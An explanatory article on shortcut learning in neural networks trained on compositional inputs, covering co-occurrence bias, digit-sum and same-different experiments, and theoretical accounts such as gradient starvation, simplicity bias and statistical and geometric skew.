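# Shortcut learning on compositional inputs: when a network learns which parts go together instead of the parts

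## What is shortcut learning, and what changes when the input has several parts?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model reaches high accuracy by using a rule other than the one its designers intended. The rule works on data that resemble the training data but fails when conditions change. For instance, a network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them may miss a cow on a beach. *Composed inputs* are built from several parts that each carry their own meaning, such as two images side by side, a video of a hand doing something to an object, or a logic problem with many rules. On these inputs, a network can score well without learning the parts, by learning which parts usually appear together or which overall property of the input usually goes with which answer.

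### Training, testing and the shortcut

In supervised training, engineers show a neural network many inputs together with the correct answers, which they call labels. The network computes a function f whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes those numbers little by little so as to lower the average error over the sample:

(1/N) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N), y_N)]

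Here N is the number of examples, x is an input, y is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the label. Researchers call this procedure empirical risk minimisation. The expression doesn't depend on why a label is correct, so a network will learn a shortcut feature as long as it helps lower the error, as *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) explains for image recognition.

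A lookup table could reach zero error on the training sample, so researchers judge a network on examples it has not seen. They usually set aside a random part of the data as a test set. This test is *in-distribution* because the training and test examples come from the same distribution. An *out-of-distribution* test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as X-ray scans from a different hospital.

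*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a decision rule as any mapping from inputs to answers. Many rules fail on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on fresh in-distribution data, which is ordinary overfitting. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on both but fails out of distribution, where the intended rule would still work. People decide which rule is intended, and the training data may contain nothing that identifies it. Many papers write "spurious feature" where others write "shortcut feature". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous and traces the preference for shortcuts partly to how easily a network can extract a feature from its input.

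The standard illustration of shortcut learning is a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network (one in which every unit receives every output of the layer below) classified the training images with 100 per cent accuracy. On 2,000 test images in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent, about chance, because it had learned to use the location of the shapes and ignore the shapes themselves.

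At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A second network in the same experiment was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position, and it averaged their responses over the whole image. It scored 100 per cent on both sets because this design kept it from using location. But it may have been counting white pixels rather than recognising shape, since counting still works when the shapes move. An out-of-distribution test reveals only the shortcuts that fail on it, so ruling out pixel counting would take a test with randomised sizes.

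### A grid of combinations

The star-and-moon images vary in two properties, shape and location. In a table with a row for each of the two shapes and a column for each quarter of the canvas, the training set fills four of the eight cells. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) built an experimental framework on tables of this kind in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* The example below has four colours and four shapes.

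| | square | circle | triangle | cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | trained | trained | unseen | unseen |
| **blue** | unseen | trained | trained | unseen |
| **green** | unseen | unseen | trained | trained |
| **yellow** | trained | unseen | unseen | trained |

*Primitive concepts* are the reusable parts or properties from which the inputs are built. Here they are colour and shape, each with four possible values. A *combination* is one choice of value for every primitive concept, such as "red square", and occupies one cell. *Coverage* is which of the possible cells the training set contains. *Compositional generalization* is correct behaviour in the unseen cells when every row and every column has at least one trained cell. The training set in this table includes red things and triangles but no red triangles, and the test is whether the network can name both properties of a red triangle.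 A purple triangle would test something different, because purple never occurred in training.

Uselis and colleagues describe such a table by two numbers: n, the number of values each concept can take, and k, the number of combinations in which each value appears during training. The table above has n = 4 and k = 2, so training covers 8 of 16 cells. If k stays at 2 and n rises to 10, training covers 20 of 100 cells. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of concepts, and five concepts with ten values each give 100,000. Even in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images from the web, most cells were empty when they tabulated nouns against adjectives. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple" occurred rarely or never.

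Gaps in the table give a network information that it should not need. Suppose that the eight trained cells above are equally common. Red squares then make up one eighth of the images, whereas if colour and shape varied independently they would make up one sixteenth. The general condition appears in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) as an inequality between a joint distribution and the product of two separate ones:

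P(u, v) ≠ P(u) × P(v)

where u is the feature that ought to decide the answer and v is the one that merely accompanies it. This unevenness is *co-occurrence bias*. In the table, a guesser who sees only the colour can name the shape correctly half the time, against a quarter of the time if all sixteen cells were equally common. Had training covered only red squares, blue circles, green triangles and yellow crosses, colour would settle the shape completely, and a network could name every shape in the training set while being blind to shape. Empty cells are the extreme case. The bias is also there when every cell has some examples and a few cells have most of them.

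The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. A *whole-input network* maps the entire composed input to the answer with no built-in division into parts, so it can use any regularity that spans them. A *part-wise network* processes each part separately, usually with the same weights, and then combines the results. This is straightforward for two images side by side, but much harder for the colour and shape of a single object, because they occupy the same pixels.

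### One part predicts another, or the whole predicts the answer

If drawers in a collection of home videos appear mostly while somebody is opening them, a program trained to describe the action can do well by spotting the drawer and answering "opening". It will then give the same answer when somebody pushes the drawer shut. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in networks that label each video with a verb and an object. After recognising the object, these networks often predict the verb that accompanied it most frequently in training, whatever the motion in the video. They confused opening with closing on verb–object pairs absent from training, even though every verb and object in those pairs had appeared there. The paper describes the training data as sparse, with most verb–object pairs missing, and skewed, with a few frequent pairs dominating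 the rest.

This is a *part-to-part* correlation, in which one part of the input predicts another because the two appeared together. It also occurs in question answering. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, tended to answer "Yes", regardless of the true answer, when a question was about concepts that often appear together in training captions.

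A *whole-to-label* correlation is instead between the label and a summary of the whole input. For example, you can usually guess whether a basket of shopping costs more than fifty pounds from how full it is, without knowing any prices. But fullness doesn't determine the total, so the guess can be wrong when a nearly empty basket contains an expensive bottle of champagne.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, call such a summary a *statistical feature*. One example is the number of rules in a logic problem. Each of their problems had some facts, some if-then rules and a statement that either follows from them or does not. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In one of their datasets, statements in problems with more than 40 rules were provable well over half the time. A model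 can therefore do better than guessing by counting the rules, without doing any deduction. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on problems of this kind. It reached near-perfect accuracy on test problems generated in the same way but did much worse on problems generated by another procedure from the same space of problems.

Better coverage removes only one of the two correlations, so they need separate treatment. If every cell of the colour-and-shape table were equally common, colour would carry no information about shape, so a network could not learn a part-to-part shortcut from it. The logic problems already had full coverage in the sense that both of the procedures Zhang and colleagues used gave every problem in the space some chance of appearing. The correlation between the number of rules and provability remained because it comes from logic itself. A change in how often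 each kind of problem came up at test time was therefore enough to make BERT fail, even though it was not, strictly speaking, tested on unseen combinations.

### Why a high test score does not settle the matter

Suppose two networks are trained only on red squares, blue circles, green triangles and yellow crosses. One identifies the shape by its outline and the other by its colour. Both will call a new red square a "square", and they will agree on every other image from these four combinations, so they will get the same score on a test set of any size drawn from them. A random split always produces such a test set, because its test images come from the same combinations as its training images. The networks disagree on a red triangle, which the first calls a triangle and the second a square.

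Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, applied this reasoning to robots. They studied networks that take camera images and a written instruction as input and output arm movements. In one simulated setup, the training data contained two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, so a network could identify the task from the viewpoint without using the instruction. The in-distribution test kept these pairings, and the out-of-distribution test swapped them, showing task A from view B and task B from view A. A network that follows the instruction passes both tests, while one that follows the viewpoint passes the first but carries out the wrong task in the second.

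The researchers also counted the crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, a figure they call the shortcut rate. A low score on the crossed test would be hard to interpret without this figure, because a robot can also fail by attempting the instructed task and mishandling the bowl.

A combination can be an easy test even if its cell in the table of training combinations is empty. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained networks to carry out short sequences of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most frequent letter. Different sequences sometimes amount to the same function. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, keeping only the vowels and then returning the most frequent letter gives the same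 result as applying the two operations in reverse order. A network can then answer correctly on a sequence it never saw in training because it has learned an equivalent one. When the researchers removed this overlap between training and test sequences, the accuracy of networks trained only on final outputs fell to nearly zero. They argue that a combination should count as new only if it produces an input–output mapping that training did not contain. This standard is stricter than requiring an empty cell, and it seems the right one wherever the parts are operations.

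### Where the concern came from

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) explains their position with the example that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that manipulates symbols has this property by default because it builds both sentences from the same parts, but a neural network doesn't have to represent the parts at all.

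Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make the point with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could use the language perfectly with only a list of the four, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four rather than just some of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument was therefore about explanation. Compositional generalization is behaviour, and a network could achieve it without answering that argument.

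People still disagree about how far networks have come on either count. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 that a special training regime had met the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the resulting model does poorly on rules even slightly outside its training data and behaves unsystematically on many problems within it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable. It accepts that a gap between networks and people remains but judges it smaller than ever.

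In computer vision the same concern was called *dataset bias*, which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros surveyed in 2011. Most photographs of cows contain grass because cows usually stand on it, so the correlation enters the data even when nobody has been careless. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

Language researchers found shortcuts in datasets written by crowd workers. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers received the premises and wrote hypotheses with patterns that helped predict the label. To write a hypothesis that neither followed nor contradicted, they often added a purpose, so a woman selling bamboo sticks became a woman selling them to provide for her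 family. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) called these patterns annotation artifacts and reports that a simple classifier performed well without seeing the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on hypotheses written by language models, and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis again reached high accuracy.

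## How can a network answer correctly about two images without recognising either?

A network can label a pair of images from only one of them, just as a classifier can label a pair of sentences from the hypothesis alone. Suppose two images each show a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, and the network has to output the sum of the digits. There are sixteen ordered pairs of digits, but the training set contains only (0,1), (1,0), (2,3) and (3,2), each in many handwritings. The labels give only the sum, not the individual digits. The table shows the true sum of every pair, with the training pairs in bold.

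| | second digit 0 | second digit 1 | second digit 2 | second digit 3 | answer from the first image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first digit 0** | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **first digit 1** | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **first digit 2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 5 |
| **first digit 3** | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 | 5 |

The training pairs that begin with 0 or 1 add up to 1, and those that begin with 2 or 3 add up to 5. The first image therefore determines the label, and a network can score 100 per cent in training while ignoring the second image. It can do this without recognising the first digit either, because any visual difference that separates 0s and 1s from 2s and 3s is enough. Testing the network on new handwritten digits won't reveal the shortcut if the test uses the same four pairs.

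The rule gets all 12 of the other pairs wrong. Each first digit appeared with only one second digit in training, and the rule always gives the sum of those two. Any other second digit makes a different sum.

The network fails partly because none of the 12 new pairs adds up to 1 or 5, the only labels in its training data. But the first-image rule can also fail on sums that did appear in training. If the training pairs were (0,2), (2,0), (1,3) and (3,1), the labels would be 2 and 4, and two of the new pairs would have familiar sums, since (1,1) adds up to 2 and (2,2) adds up to 4. The first-image rule would answer 4 for (1,1) and 2 for (2,2), and would still score 0 out of 12.

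### How many rules fit the four pairs

Nothing in a whole-input network ties its answer on (0,2) to its answers on (0,1) and (3,2). The original training set leaves 12 pairs free, and each can receive any of the seven possible sums from 0 to 6. The number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is therefore

7¹² = 13,841,287,201

or about 13.8 billion. Only one of them is addition. A function picked at random from this collection would get 12/7, or about 1.7, of the new pairs right on average, so the first-image rule does worse than a random pick.

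Extra information reduces the number of functions that fit the training pairs, but slowly. If the network ignored the order of the images by design, eight unordered pairs would still be free, leaving 7⁸ or about 5.8 million functions. Without that constraint, each additional training pair divides the number by seven, so seven functions would still fit with 15 of the 16 pairs in training. By contrast, in a part-wise network with addition built in, only four ways of labelling the digits would fit the original training pairs.

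The count treats every image of a 0 as the same input, so it understates how many functions a network that works on pixels could learn. It also doesn't show which function training will produce. That depends on the network and the training algorithm as well as the data, so the functions aren't all equally likely.

### Sums of handwritten digits

Dai and Muggleton (2020) ran a larger version of this problem, with all ten digits, in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*. Each input was a sequence of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the label was the sum of the digits. The 3,000 training sequences had two to five digits, and the test sequences had up to 100.

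One baseline was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step. The same convolutional layers process every image, so it isn't strictly a whole-input network. But it is trained only on the final sum, so nothing forces its internal state to record the digits. Another baseline was an LSTM with a neural accumulator, a component designed for arithmetic.

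They compared these networks with their own system, MetaAbd, which can add and multiply numbers from the start. In MetaAbd, a convolutional network proposes a digit for each image, with a probability. A logic program then searches for a procedure and a reading of the digits that together produce the correct total. For example, if three images add up to 6 and the network assigns high probability to two of them showing 2 and 3, the remaining image must show 1. The system then uses that inferred 1 as a label to train the convolutional network.

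The table gives the average distance between the predicted sum and the true sum.

| system | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 15.3 | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with accumulator | 6.1 | 29.9 | 435.4 |
| LSTM with accumulator, 10,000 training examples | 1.9 | 21.5 | 424.2 |
| LSTM with accumulator, image layers pretrained on one example of each digit | 0.9 | 21.2 | 426.1 |
| MetaAbd | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
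| MetaAbd, image layers pretrained on one example of each digit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

For comparison, someone who never looked at the images and always guessed the average sum would be off by about 5 for five random digits, where the average is 22.5. For ten digits, they would be off by about 7.

The plain LSTM was off by 15.3 on five digits, a length included in its training set. That is much worse than blind guessing, so it had failed to learn the task at all from 3,000 examples. A shortcut would have worked on data like the training data. This part of the comparison is about sample efficiency, meaning how many examples a learner needs. MetaAbd had less to learn because it began with arithmetic.

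With 10,000 training examples, the LSTM with an accumulator was off by only 1.9 on five digits but by 21.5 on ten, about three times as much as the guesser. Increasing the training set to this size cut the error by more than two thirds on five digits, just over a quarter on ten, and less than 3 per cent on 100. Sample efficiency can't easily explain that pattern. The extra examples mostly improved a rule that works for short sequences and fails on longer ones.

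This doesn't prove that the network failed to recognise the digits, because it could have recognised all ten and still been unable to keep a running total over a long sequence. When tested on single images, it named the digit correctly 8.85 per cent of the time, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that it could produce fairly good sums without being able to name the individual digits. But it was never trained on single images, so the unfamiliar length may have caused some of those errors.

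### Handwritten equations and formulas

In *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) used images of binary equations such as 1+10=11, each labelled only as correct or incorrect. Their system, the Neural-Logical Machine, could split an equation into two numbers and a result, and could carry from one column to the next. It had to learn from the data both which image stood for which symbol and what each pair of binary digits adds up to.

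This system trained on equations of five to eight symbols, and its accuracy stayed above 80 per cent on equations of up to 26 symbols. The researchers compared it with a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a sequence in both directions, and with a differentiable neural computer, which has an external memory. The accuracy of both networks fell quickly towards chance as the equations grew longer.

The two networks failed on the same kind of data they had trained on, which included every length from 5 to 26, so this wasn't a failure to generalise. The experiment is good evidence that built-in arithmetic helps a system learn from fewer and shorter examples, but not that the networks had learned a shortcut.

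The same caution applies to HWF, a dataset of handwritten formulas that Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning*. A system sees an image of a formula and receives only its result as a label. When the system gets the result wrong, their method works backwards to find a change to the recognised symbols that would correct it. This method learned faster and from less data than reinforcement learning, which discards readings that give a wrong result. But both systems already included symbolic arithmetic, so the experiment compared ways to train such a system and did not test whole-input networks.

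### Same or different?

In experiments on sameness, a network has to decide whether two shapes in a picture are identical apart from their position. These experiments separate the two explanations better, because many networks do learn the task on familiar kinds of image. The answer depends on the relation between the shapes, so knowing what either one is called doesn't help.

Much of this research uses the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems published in 2011. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes how early convolutional networks did well on its spatial problems but poorly on its same-different problems. One of the studies behind that finding, from 2018, tested only small networks of up to six layers. Funke and Borowski's team tried a 50-layer network, which scored above 90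 per cent, according to the science magazine Nautilus. However, their test images came from the same generator as their training images.

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) took the same 50-layer design, ResNet-50, already trained to classify photographs, and trained it further on 28,000 SVRT images of randomly generated outlines. They then tested it on 5,600 images from each of ten sets. One set came from the original generator, and the other nine used the same rule with shapes drawn differently.

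The researchers reported AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher "same" score to a randomly chosen "same" image than to a randomly chosen "different" one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A badly placed cut-off between "same" and "different" can lower a network's accuracy but doesn't affect its AUC.

| test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| random outlines, as in training | above 0.9 |
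| irregular, regular or open polygons | 0.8 or higher |
| polygons with a line two pixels wide instead of one; polygons paired with scrambled copies | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| polygons in random colours; filled polygons; angular lines; arrows | 0.7 or lower |

Filling the shapes with black lowered the network's score to the lowest band, even though it doesn't change whether the shapes are the same. The network had learned a rule that worked on new outlines from the generator used in training but stopped working once the shapes were filled. That fits the definition of a shortcut, although the experiment doesn't identify the rule.

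More varied training helped, but unevenly. When Puebla and Bowers trained models on nine of the sets and tested them on the tenth, most scores improved, but every model still did poorly on the angular lines. They then trained models on all ten sets and tested them on four new ones. The models scored 0.7 to 0.8 on rectangles and no more than 0.7 on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The models tended to label different shapes "same".

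The networks could process the unfamiliar images well enough to locate the two shapes, but not to compare them. The researchers had also trained them to report whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one, and they did this almost perfectly on the same new images. Putting the two shapes in separate images and processing both with the same weights improved some scores but still didn't produce reliable generalization.

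This test is harder than filling an empty cell in a table of combinations, because the arrows and connected circles contain shapes that were absent from the network's training data. Compositional generalization, as defined earlier, involves only familiar parts. A network could pass a test on new pairs of familiar shapes and still fail this one.

### A different way of training small networks

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) used the same ten sets to train small networks with two, four and six convolutional layers and no pretraining. After ordinary training on all ten sets, the networks scored close to 50 per cent on new images of the same ten kinds, with a few exceptions. So, unlike ResNet-50, they had mostly failed to learn any method that worked.

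The researchers then changed the training algorithm and kept the data exactly the same. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights with a low total loss over all the tasks, where each kind of shape counts as a task. Their alternative, a form of *meta-learning*, looks for starting weights θ that do well after a small adjustment to each task t:

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

Here Lₜ is the loss on task t, ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the size of the adjustment. In each round the network trains on four to ten labelled images of one kind and is then tested on three more. A rule that suits only polygons is a poor starting point for arrows, so the procedure favours what the tasks have in common.

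With this training, the six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten sets. When the researchers left out each set in turn and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95 per cent or higher for seven of the ten. Accuracy was lower on arrows, angular lines and scrambled shapes, though even the angular lines were above chance.

The result undermines the idea that convolutional networks can't represent sameness. But it isn't directly comparable with Puebla and Bowers's result, because this method gives the network a few labelled images to learn from before it answers, and ResNet-50 got none from the sets left out of its training.

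### Pretrained vision models

Pretraining on a broad collection of images can make a much larger difference. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues started with CLIP models, which are trained to match images with their captions. The researchers then trained them further on one of four kinds of object: black outlines they called squiggles, handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, or photographs of objects. Each training set had 6,400 images, and the test images always showed new objects.

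The best results came from a vision transformer, a network that can relate any patch of an image directly to any other patch. The table shows its median accuracy in per cent over five training runs.

| trained on | tested on squiggles | tested on characters | tested on textured shapes | tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
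| textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

A pretrained transformer trained on squiggles could judge sameness in all four sets. This is strong evidence against the view that standard networks can't learn the relation, although one of the five runs generalised much less well. The transformer averaged 97.8 per cent on the other three sets, compared with 83.9 per cent for CLIP's version of ResNet-50, which was also trained on squiggles. Without pretraining, the same networks stayed at chance even on new squiggles.

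In the textured-shapes set, two different objects always differed in shape, texture and colour, so a network could get every answer right by comparing colours alone. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, and the model trained on textured shapes scored 50 per cent on them. A badly placed cut-off between "same" and "different" explains only part of that drop. Tartaglini and colleagues found that vision transformers generally tended to compare colour or texture when they could. Training on the easier set therefore produced a perfect score in distribution but a less general rule, as training on the four digit pairs did.

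More recent models can also pick out more complex relations, at least in simple pictures. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text. They showed each model two sample pictures with the same made-up name. The samples shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, but used different shapes. The model then had to choose which of two other pictures had that name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern.

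OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose it only 32 and 43 per cent of the time, and more often chose the familiar objects. When told to think step by step, they chose the pattern 83 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers treat these figures as a measure of preference rather than accuracy, since a made-up name has no correct meaning. The figures therefore do not directly measure shortcut learning, but they show that a model may match familiar objects by default even when it can find the relation.

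The choice also depended on details that should not matter. When Minegishi and colleagues randomly varied the colours and sizes, without changing which objects counted as red or small, the open model Gemma-4-E4B chose the pattern about 50 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. A larger model in the same family fell only from about 100 to 92 per cent. When the relation to find was equality of number, even GPT-5.4 dropped to 82.5 per cent.

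## Why does training favour co-occurrence over the parts?

With the four digit pairs, either image alone predicts the sum, so the data don't determine which one a network will use. Most cues are less evenly matched. One may be larger, simpler or more common than another, and training then makes the network depend on it more, even if both always predict the correct answer.

### Two cues that always agree

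Suppose every training image shows either a red square or a blue circle, and a model has to name the shape. The label y is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The model receives a colour cue, which is 3 for red and −3 for blue, and a shape cue, which is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Colour is the shortcut, and its cue is larger in magnitude because colour fills more of the image than the outline does.

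Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "square". The model's probability for the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−y × score)), and the loss is −log p. For each image, gradient descent changes each weight by

η × (1 − p) × y × cue

where η is a small step size. The factor (1 − p) is the same for both weights. In every training image, y × cue is 3 for colour and 1 for shape, so each step adds three times as much to the colour weight. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 to 1.

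The score multiplies each weight by its cue again, so a cue's size counts twice. If the shape weight is c, the colour weight is 3c, so colour adds 9c to a red square's score and shape adds c. With η = 0.1, the weights after one step are 0.15 for colour and 0.05 for shape, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 62 per cent, which rises to 71 per cent after two steps.

A red circle scores 9c − c = 8c, so the model classifies it as a square. This happens for every positive c, and longer training only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The model has still learned something about shape, since it correctly classifies a grey square, which has a colour cue of 0 and scores c. It fails only when colour contradicts shape, which never happened in the training images.

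### Learning one cue slows the other

The factor (1 − p) shrinks as the answers improve, regardless of which cue improved them, so colour removes most of the error that would have driven the model to learn shape. By the time the shape weight reaches 0.5, the total score is 5 and the factor is about 0.007. If shape had been the only cue, the factor at the same weight would be 0.38, and the next step would be about 56 times as large.

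*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect *gradient starvation* and described it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data and z₂* the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening feature 1 makes the network less responsive to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and training links them. The proof assumes two possible labels, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training.

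In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

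Another experiment used coloured MNIST digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent on the test. When the researchers penalised large output scores, which keeps (1 − p) from shrinking so far, the network scored 68.4 per cent. The penalised network had learned shape as well as colour. On images with the colour but no digit, it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network.

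That is closer to what a composed input requires than ignoring colour would be. But the experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them, and colour predicted the training labels better. They also used the test data to tune the penalty.

### Simple cues and prominent cues

A cue can also be easy to learn because the boundary it needs is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible from that cue. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, the boundary needs two.

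They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained briefly on data with one cue of each kind, comes to depend almost entirely on the one-piece cue. With d input values, its weights on that cue are larger by a factor of roughly √d. Both cues predict the label perfectly, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined features more generally and established the bias for networks of this type in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

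In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images of a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Training therefore included only two of the four possible pairings of digit and vehicle. Four standard vision networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they answered from the digit. Swapping the digits at random made their outputs random, while swapping the photographs had no effect. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of the four designs scored 95.4 per cent when trained on them alone.

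Simplicity can even outweigh reliability. In another of their datasets, a one-piece cue was right 95 per cent of the time and several more complex cues were always right. The networks relied on the one-piece cue and made the resulting errors, even after the researchers had searched over batch sizes and other training settings.

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built each input by adding two features together, each multiplied by its own amplification factor. Compared with the statistically best classifier, trained networks relied too heavily on the more amplified feature, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

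Linear models showed almost no such bias, unlike the logistic regression above, because both features in these data were sometimes wrong. In that case no set of weights fits every example, so the loss has one lowest point, and tripling the size of a feature divides its best weight by three. When the features are never wrong, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the ratio between the weights depends on the path training takes.

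For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, Hermann and colleagues proved that the more influential feature is the one with the larger value of

a × μ

where μ increases with predictivity. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The proof relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. An amplification of 1.24 might have a tiny effect, and the experiments on depth used a ratio of 64.

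ResNet-18 showed the same bias on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied too much on the larger object, even when that object's colour predicted the label less reliably than the smaller object's. Availability may also explain why networks trained on videos learn objects faster than verbs, since an object is visible in a single frame.

### Shortcuts with exceptions

Real shortcuts usually fail on some training examples, such as the occasional cow on a beach. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two reasons why a classifier would still follow such a shortcut, even when the intended feature always predicts the correct label and a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes.

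One is how often the shortcut agrees with the label, which they call *statistical skew*. Suppose the colour and shape cues both have size 1, and colour agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training images. The first step from zero changes the colour and shape weights in the ratio

(2p − 1) to 1

or 0.8 to 1 if p is 0.9. Given unlimited time, gradient descent would make the colour weight negligible by comparison, but the ratio falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. For p = 0.9 and an exponential loss, the colour weight levels off near 1.1 while the shape weight keeps growing slowly. Reducing the ratio from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about 240 times as long.

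To test this in neural networks, the researchers took a dataset in which the shortcut was correct for half the images and copied the images that agreed with it until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies contained nothing new, yet networks trained on the larger set relied more on the shortcut.

The other cause, *geometric skew*, remains even after unlimited training. A classifier generally needs larger weights to fit more examples, perhaps because a larger dataset includes more difficult ones. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions from the intended features, divided by the size needed to fit the whole dataset from them. With a shortcut cue of size 1, the weight on the shortcut, w, then satisfies

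1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

Training leads to the smallest weights that fit the data with a fixed safety margin. The weights can be smaller if the shortcut handles most examples and the intended features handle the exceptions. If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8, and if r is 0.9, w is at most about 0.11. As the exceptions disappear, r approaches zero and w approaches 1, which is large enough for a reversed shortcut to reverse many answers. The extreme case is an empty cell in a table of combinations, where there are no exceptions.

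These results are for linear classifiers that receive the shortcut and the intended features as separate numbers. This setup describes a coloured line added to a photograph better than it describes the colour and shape of a single object, which occupy the same pixels.

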